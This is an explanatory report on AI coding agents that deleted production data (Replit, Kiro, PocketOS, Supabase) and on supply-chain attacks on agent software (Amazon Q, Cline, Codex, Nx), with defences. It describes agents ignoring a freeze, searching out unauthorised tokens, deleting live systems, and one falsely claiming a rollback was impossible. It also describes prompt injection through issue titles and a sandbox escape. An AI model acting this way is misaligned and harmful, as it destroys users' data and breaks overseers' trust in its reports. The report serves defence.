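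Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live course platform while helping Grigorev set up a second website on AWS. The agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's laptop with access to the production account, so no pipeline or pull request was involved.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev says he put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate. He had also recently changed laptops and thought Terraform's state was in shared storage, but it was in a file on the old machine. Without that file, Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist and planned to build everything again.

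In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he had expected five or six. He was running Claude with permission checks off, so Terraform started applying the plan before he could react. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources. He told Claude to delete only those and leave production alone.

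While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the production one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then suggested that a Terraform destroy would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The state file now described the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, private network, load balancers and the cluster that ran the site.

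The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automatic backups also disappeared, because AWS had received a request to delete them. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a snapshot that his account no longer showed. AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev describes the recovery as complete, but if the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m. on the 26th, anything students submitted later that day could still be missing.

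Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. But the details of what Claude did come mainly from Grigorev, who blames himself, not the agent. He overlooked warning signs and approved the deletion. Claude overwrote the state file, which determined what Terraform would delete, and apparently didn't check the new contents before proposing to delete everything listed. Its instruction to spare production had no effect because Terraform used only the state file.

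### Limiting what a plan or an apply can do

Plans and applies can use separate identities, because a plan mainly needs to read the cloud account while an apply has to change it. The hotel company could give jobs on any branch a read-only role and reserve the powerful role for a production environment that requires a reviewer. For customers of HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service, AWS's trust rule can distinguish the plan phase from the apply phase. An agent on a laptop could also use the read-only role, which would have made the destroy fail in Grigorev's case.

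Even a read-only role carries risk, because the state often contains passwords and planning runs plug-ins that the configuration files select. An agent that edits those files may therefore be able to run code with the role's access. The pipeline should also save the plan that the reviewer approved and apply exactly that one, since the changes in a new plan made after the merge may differ from those the reviewer read.

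**Policy checks.** A program can read the plan and reject, for example, any deletion of a database, any new administrator or any trust rule that accepts a whole organisation. Unlike a tired human reviewer, it checks every entry in a long plan the same way, but it catches only what someone thought to forbid. It also has to run where the agent can't skip it, since a check in the pipeline wouldn't have stopped a command on Grigorev's laptop.

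Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform refuses a plan that would delete the protected resource, but the setting is part of the resource's entry, so removing the entry also removes the protection. AWS rejects the deletion request even if it doesn't come from Terraform. Grigorev notes that someone can still turn the protection off deliberately. An agent trying to get a failed apply to work might also do so, unless its identity lacks permission to change the setting.

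Protection on the database wouldn't have saved the rest of the platform. Grigorev also moved the state to shared storage, put the new site in its own Terraform project and created backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform. Every night a job restores the latest backup and queries it to confirm that it works. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. He told Rootly that an agent shouldn't be able to reach production at all, but he kept a single AWS account because separate ones seemed too much work for one person.

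**Limits on granting permissions.** Google Cloud recommends that the deployment role have no standing permission to create roles or give them new permissions, and that such changes require a second approval or a temporary grant. It also suggests letting the deployment role update existing groups of resources but not create new ones, though this limit would be weak by itself because an update can add a new role to an existing group. If the pipeline has to create roles, the company can let it create only those that carry an AWS permissions boundary, which sets the most a role may do.

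Many companies also define these limits in Terraform. If the hotel company keeps its trust rules, policy checks and permissions boundary in the same repository as its server definitions, and the same role applies them all, an agent could propose a change and loosen the limits that would block it in the same pull request. The company can prevent this by keeping the limits in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, and having a different role apply them.

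## Agents that deleted production data

Grigorev saw Claude's proposal before Terraform deleted his course platform, but in three better-known cases, the agent reportedly chose the destructive step itself. Each time, the system accepted the agent's credentials, so the agent didn't need an exploit.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit by telling the platform's agent what he wanted. According to SaaStr, Replit used one database for both development and the published app, rather than two as Lemkin had assumed, so the agent could change the live data while it worked.

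Around 18 July, Lemkin declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. A file of standing instructions also told it to show every proposed change and wait for permission. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's later statement that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran a command without permission. This type of command makes a database's structure match the project's code. Madden (2026), who works for the database toolmaker Prisma, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that toolmakers intend such commands for development, and that the commands delete any data that no longer fits the code.

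If the agent's account is right and the database was already empty when it looked, this command didn't empty it. The agent may have misread the database, or one of its earlier steps may have deleted the data. In a statement quoted in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, but he didn't say how.

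The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. On 20 July Lemkin complained about this publicly and reported another violation seconds later. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) connects Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings with a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent created, so it's unclear how often he had warned the agent about the live data.

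The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. heise online reports that the records were real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work.

SaaStr says the agent "lied" and tried to conceal the deletion. It also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain a wrong answer without intent to deceive. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature, that Lemkin never published his full prompts, and that calling a quickly built test project "production" is an overstatement. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit agreed to compensate Lemkin.

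### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on the incident, based on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval.

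The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's two mainland China regions. Neither the Financial Times account nor Amazon's mentions any lost customer data, so recovery apparently meant getting the service running again. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" and hasn't confirmed that it lasted 13 hours.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, rather than AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The company also told reporters that it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

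Much of this is reasonable. A faulty script with Kiro's role could have deleted the same environment, and a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever commands Kiro issued. Ordinary automation can do more damage. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

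The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete a live environment. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't address the report that Kiro made this choice. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default. If so, either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. Either could count as user error, but the fixes would be different.

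Judging whether AI's involvement was a coincidence requires comparing how often agents and engineers make destructive mistakes per change. Amazon is well placed to make that comparison but has given no figures. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for its AI tools. At that level of use, AI tools would be involved in many incidents even if they made mistakes no more often than people do.

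The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon agent, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the agent disrupted something internal.

Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder thinks these measures seem inconsistent with the claim of simple user error. But they would make sense whether the engineer or the agent was at fault, since a second person could catch a bad decision by either. The Stack notes that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer. Because Kiro used an engineer's permissions, it may be hard to tell from the logs which of them did what.

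### Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

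The agent searched for a token that would let it delete a Railway volume and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Several safeguards failed or didn't apply. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but neither could block the request. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation, although its website would have held the same deletion for 48 hours so that a user could undo it.

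The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS was still billing its newest customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

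Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. According to Crane's post, however, 30 hours had passed and Railway had still not been able to say whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps. Railway later recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane and Railway disagree about how the token and the backups worked. Crane says every Railway token has full power over the account. In Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. These limits control where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token for managing domains couldn't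 delete a database. A token restricted to the production environment might still have allowed this deletion.

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab replies that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived, but PocketOS couldn't restore that copy itself and didn't know over the weekend whether it would get its data back.

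### Later deletions

On 28 July 2026, a developer's agent emptied the live database of a personal website within about ten minutes. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the Supabase-hosted database and let it run commands and repair problems on its own. The agent used a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes without asking at the start of every run, and the agent gave it the live database's address instead.

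The command reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the project's outdated files didn't include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. This account and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* are both based mainly on the developer's Reddit post.

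In September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, a type of Windows link that makes one folder lead to another. Deleting what looks like a temporary folder can therefore remove files stored elsewhere.

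A case from October shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish an agent's role. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper's sources, who said an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. Nobody has shown that a coding agent was involved. The backup system failed, and the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, much as Amazon had.

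Anthropic's models were involved in the Replit, PocketOS and Supabase cases, but this may be because so many developers use them. A user on Google's developer forum says the company's Antigravity agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped another Supabase database after the user asked for help with an administrator's login (*Critical Bug Report*).

These cases can't show how often agents delete production data. The AI Incident Database includes an incident only if someone has reported it elsewhere. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. Both methods favour dramatic incidents that someone was willing to make public, so a bank that quietly restored a backup would probably not appear. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling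 agents, and its list is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for estimating risk. Calculating a rate would require the number of tasks agents perform on live systems, and a fair comparison with people would require the same figures for them.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Confusion between test and live | Access beyond what the task needed | Confirmation from outside the agent | Backups |
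|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database served both | Could change live data during development | None | Survived, though the agent said they hadn't |
| Kiro | None reported | Engineer's role was broader than expected | No second person's approval | Not reported |
| PocketOS | Agent apparently took the volume for a test one | Token for domains could delete storage | None through the API | Disappeared with the data, except for Railway's separate copy |
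| Supabase | Live database used as a disposable one | Direct write access to live data | None | Restored part of the data |

Software often identifies test and live systems only by an address or a string of random characters, and the same command works on both. An engineer may remember which one the business depends on, but an agent knows this only if it has read it somewhere, and it may not check before acting.

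The confusion would have been harmless if the agent's credentials had worked only on the test system, but they also gave it access to live data, and without a confirmation step nobody could catch the mistake in time. Whether the company lost an afternoon or three months of bookings then depended on its backups. Kiro fits this pattern least well, since no account suggests that it confused two environments.

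Madden argues that such cases are failures of tools more than of agents. When a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task then uses that option. This criticism is fair, although it also supports Madden's case for adopting Prisma's new version. It doesn't fully explain the PocketOS case, where the agent searched for a credential it hadn't been given for the task.

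### Why a confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as an admission "on the record", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises being skeptical of details that come from the chatbot.

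A language model writes an explanation like this by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a user demanding to know what went wrong. A list of broken rules fits that well, whatever led to the deletion. One rule the agent quoted was about destructive Git commands and didn't mention storage volumes, but the agent applied it to the deletion anyway.

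The Replit agent was wrong about something much more important when it said the data was gone for good. Lemkin initially believed it, but he told Nolan he would now challenge such a claim.

A confession can still be useful where it describes actions that can be checked. The developer in the Supabase case could check the agent's report by looking at the tables, and Crane could check Railway's records to see which token the agent had used. But "I panicked" and "I guessed" describe causes that neither of them could check this way. The reasoning the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence, if the product saved it, though it could also be incomplete.

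Investigators could learn more by rerunning the task many times from the same starting point and changing one condition at a time. If adding "production" to the volume's name stops the agent from deleting it, the agent probably mistook live data for test data, and clearer labels would help. If the agent still deletes the volume, labels won't be enough. Investigators can't tell from a confession which explanation is right, or whether the agent made a mistake or is misaligned and making an excuse.

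### Separating test data from live data

Replit made the most thorough change, separating development and production databases. Masad began the rollout within days of Lemkin's complaint, but an app copied under the old system could still share a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify the production database. It can read live data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete that data but could still disclose it. The agent can also affect production indirectly, because publishing the app copies structural changes from the development database to the production one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test them on a temporary copy and waits for approval. As with a renamed database in Terraform, a renamed table loses its data unless someone confirms the rename,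 and a customer who can't program may not understand what they're being asked.

For the hotel-booking company, separation would mean giving the agent a test database of invented guests and a password that the live database rejects. If the agent tried to connect to the live database by mistake, it would get an error. The live password must also be absent from every file the agent can read, whereas PocketOS left its token in a file its agent could read. Madden makes the same point about Prisma's own safeguards, since no tool can stop a program that has the live credentials from connecting directly.

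### Confirmation and delay

A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't complete it. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, or sending a request by text message or email. But an agent can look up the name and type it, and it could answer an email if it's connected to the inbox. An approval on an employee's phone is safer, provided the hosting company sends it and describes what will be deleted, because the agent might describe the production database as a leftover test volume.

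Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, unless a person consents. Version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, so the mistake in the Supabase case can't happen in that version. It still has an option to accept data loss in advance, but only for the deletions in the current plan. An agent can use this option, so a mistaken plan could still delete a table.

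Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its API, as it already did for deletions made on its website, and it also delays deleting the backups. Unlike a confirmation, a delay can help even if nobody recognises the mistake beforehand. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. It might not be enough for a database that people use once a month. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to the database and deletes or overwrites individual records.

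Railway recommends that agents connect through a service that uses short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse one of those tools, or bypass the service if it finds an account-wide token in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. A single request deleted PocketOS's own backups along with its data. The agent's credentials couldn't delete Railway's disaster copies, but only Railway could reach them. The hotel company could keep nightly copies in a separate cloud account, where the production system can add new backups but not change or remove old ones. An agent with full control of production could then permanently delete only the bookings made since the last copy.

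Restoring a backup can also destroy data, because it replaces the current version with an older one. Replit asks the user to type a word before it restores a production backup, but an agent with access to the page could type it, as with the volume's name. Replit keeps the replaced data, though only its support staff can recover it.

The Swedish producers' backup system failed when they needed it, so the hotel company should also test its backups regularly, as Grigorev now does. Before an accident happens, someone should write down how to restore one. Lemkin had a working rollback from the start, but he asked the agent that had deleted his data about recovering it.

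## Attacks on the software of coding agents themselves

At PocketOS, an agent made a bad decision and deleted one company's data. An attacker who changes a coding agent's software could do similar damage at many companies at once, because everyone who installs the update gets the change.

Developers usually install a coding agent as an extension for their code editor or as a command-line program from a package registry, and many let it update automatically. The vendor's release process is therefore a chokepoint through which code reaches many other organisations. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had passed five million installations by early 2026, and its vendor has described moving 11 million users of the VS Code extension to new underlying software.

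The new version runs with whatever access each user has given the agent. If all the hotel-booking company's developers use the same extension, one laptop may have a login for the bookings database and another a key to the cloud account. An attacker doesn't need to know which laptop holds which credential, because a harmful update can search them all. A malicious version of the date library could do this too, but the activity would stand out less coming from an agent, which reads files, runs commands and contacts outside servers as part of its normal work.

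### Plain-language instructions

Malware scanners mostly look for known harmful code or suspicious behaviour. An attacker who controls an agent's software can replace the harmful code with a paragraph of English asking the agent to find passwords or delete files, since the agent already has the tools to do so. Vendors write an agent's normal instructions in English too, so a scanner that wasn't built to judge their meaning is unlikely to flag one more paragraph.

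Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. Security software may still detect the results, such as thousands of files disappearing. The method is also less reliable than code, because a model can refuse or misunderstand the request.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon develops the VS Code extension for its agent, Q Developer, in a public GitHub repository. In July 2025 it built the code with CodeBuild, its own pipeline service, which held a GitHub token for the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says this token was "inappropriately scoped". It let its holder change the code as well as read it.

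A related bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how an outsider could get such a token. If CodeBuild automatically built a stranger's pull request, the stranger's code ran on a machine that had the token in memory. Amazon found that an attacker had taken the token for the extension's repository this way.

An attacker added a prompt to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They then committed the prompt, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

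A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, and Amazon says no customer's systems changed. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0, which contained it, and released 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove any remaining copies of 1.84.0. Amazon's first statement, on 23 July, mentioned only an "attempted" code change. By 25 July, Amazon had acknowledged in its bulletin that it had distributed the malicious code to users.

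The attacker claimed the prompt was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also said the commands probably wouldn't have worked. Amazon's account of a syntax error fits the attacker's claim but doesn't confirm it, since the error could have been deliberate or accidental, and an attacker whose code failed would have a reason to say the failure was intended. The attacker's mistake or restraint, rather than any check by Amazon, protected users. Amazon published its bulletin on the evening of the day 404 Media broke the story, and McLaughlin, a reporter for The Information, thought Amazon had failed the attacker's test.

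Many reports mentioned that users had installed the extension about 964,000 times. This figure counts every installation since the extension first appeared in the marketplace, including those by people who had since removed it. An automatically generated summary, OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), described it as "nearly a million users" exposed to potential harm. Only people who installed or updated the extension during the six days or less that version 1.84.0 was available could have received the malicious code. Amazon's bulletin doesn't give the number who did, but the code did not run successfully on any of their machines.

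Amazon later fixed a similar problem in some of its other public repositories. According to AWS (2026), researchers demonstrated a flaw in the filter that decides whose changes can start a build. Amazon replaced credentials, audited its open-source projects and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

### Cline, February 2026

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude-based pipeline agent to sort new issues. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, that the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could run commands on the runner.

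The agent's job could only read the code and edit issues, and had no publishing keys. However, it shared a cache of reusable files, such as downloaded components, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An outsider who steered the agent could leave altered components in the cache, and the nightly job would run them with access to its publishing secrets.

Those secrets gave the same publishing access as the ones for normal releases, because the VS Code marketplace and Open VSX, a similar store, tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. Cline also published its nightly and normal command-line versions as the same npm package.

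Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, but received no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then somebody else had probably used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown user had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, with a title that closely copied a test Khan had run in a public copy of the repository. Over the next few days, Khan saw failures in the nightly job that were consistent with a poisoned cache. This evidence is fairly strong but circumstantial, and Khan says only that the agent was the most obvious way in. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he denies running such tests on Cline's own repository.

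On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had in fact deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on the user's computer. Cline had already closed the flaw that Khan disclosed, and the attacker needed only the forgotten token, although Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attacker as exploiting that flaw eight days after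 the disclosure.

The bad release was available for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads. That is close to the program's normal traffic of about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people who installed it is unknown and probably lower, because pipelines and security scanners download packages too. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

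Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting control of a machine. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start that service. Plate seems right about this release, though the same token could have been used to publish something much worse. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. Snyk points out that a real attacker might also choose an ordinary agent, which security software would treat as a legitimate developer tool.

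StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. A user account, rather than Cline's pipeline, had published it, and it lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. npm accepted it anyway. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* says Cline had enabled publishing with short-lived pipeline credentials but apparently hadn't disabled the older method, so a stolen token still worked.

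### OpenAI's Codex, November 2026

Codex had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues had noted that an agent in OpenAI's Codex repository read the text of new issues and suggested labels. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026), of the security company Depi, traced a route from that agent to the npm package through which OpenAI distributes Codex. Developers download the package millions of times a month.

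The labelling agent ran in a sandbox with no GitHub tokens in its environment. But the program controlling the runner kept the job's tokens in memory, and the sandbox left open a debugging channel to it. In their tests, the researchers used a GitHub issue to steer the agent, escaped the sandbox and read the tokens. They then described how an attacker could use the tokens to move through a shared cache to a more privileged build, and from there to a job allowed to publish Codex.

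OpenAI didn't need a permanent npm token because npm accepted releases from its pipeline using a short-lived credential. This removes the weakness that let the attacker publish Cline, but an attacker who gets code into the publishing job can still request a valid credential.

Worty and Madder say they gained control over publishing of the real package. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious, reporting that Depi showed the commands and the token theft only in its own test setup and never published a malicious Codex release. Depi tested the escape with a sandbox that let the agent write to its workspace, whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. In June 2026, GitHub also limited cache writes by jobs that outsiders can trigger, so the cache step would depend on the job's exact permissions. The early steps are well supported, but nobody has shown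 that the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI.

OpenAI replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands, and users didn't have to do anything. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000, and the final amount was still under review in mid-November.

Each chain depended on a series of systems trusting the one before:

| Trust relation | Cline | Codex, as Depi described it |
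|---|---|---|
| The agent reads text from | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| The runner lets the agent | Run commands | Run commands in a sandbox, which failed in Depi's tests |
| A more privileged job reuses | Cached files that the agent's job could replace | Cached files, if GitHub's newer limits allow the change |
| npm accepts a release from | Anyone with the token | An approved job in OpenAI's pipeline |
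| Users install | The unauthorised version, about 4,000 times | Nothing harmful, because nobody published it |

The sandbox escape in the Codex chain is a conventional software exploit. At Cline, the agent was allowed to run commands from the start, so there was no sandbox to escape.

Vendors can also be exposed through the libraries they use. In May 2026 a malicious version of the open-source library TanStack led OpenAI to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no evidence that anyone had altered its software.

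### Nx and its victims' own agents

Attackers can also misuse agents without changing the agents' software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. A GitHub token stolen from one victim later led to the takeover of a company's AWS account, which was described earlier.

Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that one of Nx's pipeline jobs ran part of a pull request's title as code. The job's token could change the repository because Nx still had GitHub's old default permissions. The attackers used this token to start the publishing job with an altered script, which gave them Nx's npm token. No AI was involved in the break-in. The malicious packages stayed on npm for four hours. They lacked provenance, which helped Nx's maintainers trace the problem, but npm doesn't block packages without it.

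On each victim's machine, the malware collected tokens with ordinary code. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their approval prompts turned off, and prompted them in English to list files that might contain secrets. Users had already installed these agents and logged in to them, so the malware could use the agents' existing access.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and about half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed. The agents helped steal files in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and limits on which folders Gemini could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Some of the other searches covered only Nx's own folder.

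Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets among the 20,000 files stolen with the agents' help, compared with over 2,000 leaked in total, so most of the damage came from ordinary code rather than the agents' searches. The attackers kept rewording their request during the attack, and agents refused more often when it described the search as an authorised security test. These results are from 2025 models, and newer agents may be better at searching and more likely to refuse.

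Developers may also have received the malicious version through Nx's editor extension, whose automatic update feature has since been removed, according to Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* (2025).

### Waiting before an update

Khan advised Cline's users to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version known to be safe. StepSecurity sells a milder check that, by default, rejects changes that add npm packages less than two days old. A two-day wait would have kept out the malicious Nx and Cline releases, which were available for four and eight hours respectively. It might not have kept out Amazon's version 1.84.0, which came through the official release process and may have been available for up to six days.

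Waiting also delays security fixes, and it helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. StepSecurity's monitoring was able to detect the problem with Cline quickly because the release came from an unusual account. A harmful change that went through the vendor's normal pipeline would leave far fewer signs for such monitoring to detect.

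## Review and approval between a commit and a release

An agent's change normally has to pass several checks before it reaches users. Only some of them examine what the code does, while the others establish who approved the change, where the release came from or who may publish it.

| Check | What it tests | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Whether a person thinks the change is correct and useful | A flaw the reviewer doesn't notice |
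| Automated tests | Whether the program behaves as expected in cases somebody wrote down | Anything the tests don't cover |
| AI review | Whether a model finds a problem | A flaw the model misses, perhaps because the model that wrote the code missed it too |
| Required approval | Whether an authorised account has approved | A change the approver didn't read, or an approval from a stolen account |
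| Signature | Whether a file has changed since someone signed it | Harmful code already in the file |
| Build provenance | Which repository, commit and pipeline produced the file | Harmful code already in the repository |
| Registry publishing rules | Whether this account or pipeline may publish the package | A harmful release from an authorised publisher |

Branch protection can make the first four compulsory before a merge, while the other three apply to the finished package.

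Tests can cover thousands of cases in minutes, but code that passes them may still be poor. The evaluation organisation METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test, as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. An agent that edits the code can also edit the tests.

### How often people review agents' pull requests

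Many statistics on agents' pull requests come from AIDev, a dataset from public GitHub projects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from before 22 June 2025. The researchers identified agents by account names, branch names and standard messages, so they missed agents' work without these markers. They compared 7,122 of the agents' pull requests, from projects with at least 500 stars (similar to likes), with 6,628 by humans in the same projects.

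| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6,628 | 76.8% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 0.3 hours |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 17.2 hours |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 6.9 hours |

About 30% of Copilot's pull requests were neither merged nor rejected, so its final merge rate was probably higher than reported. The 18 minutes for Codex don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, because a developer may have checked it before opening the pull request.

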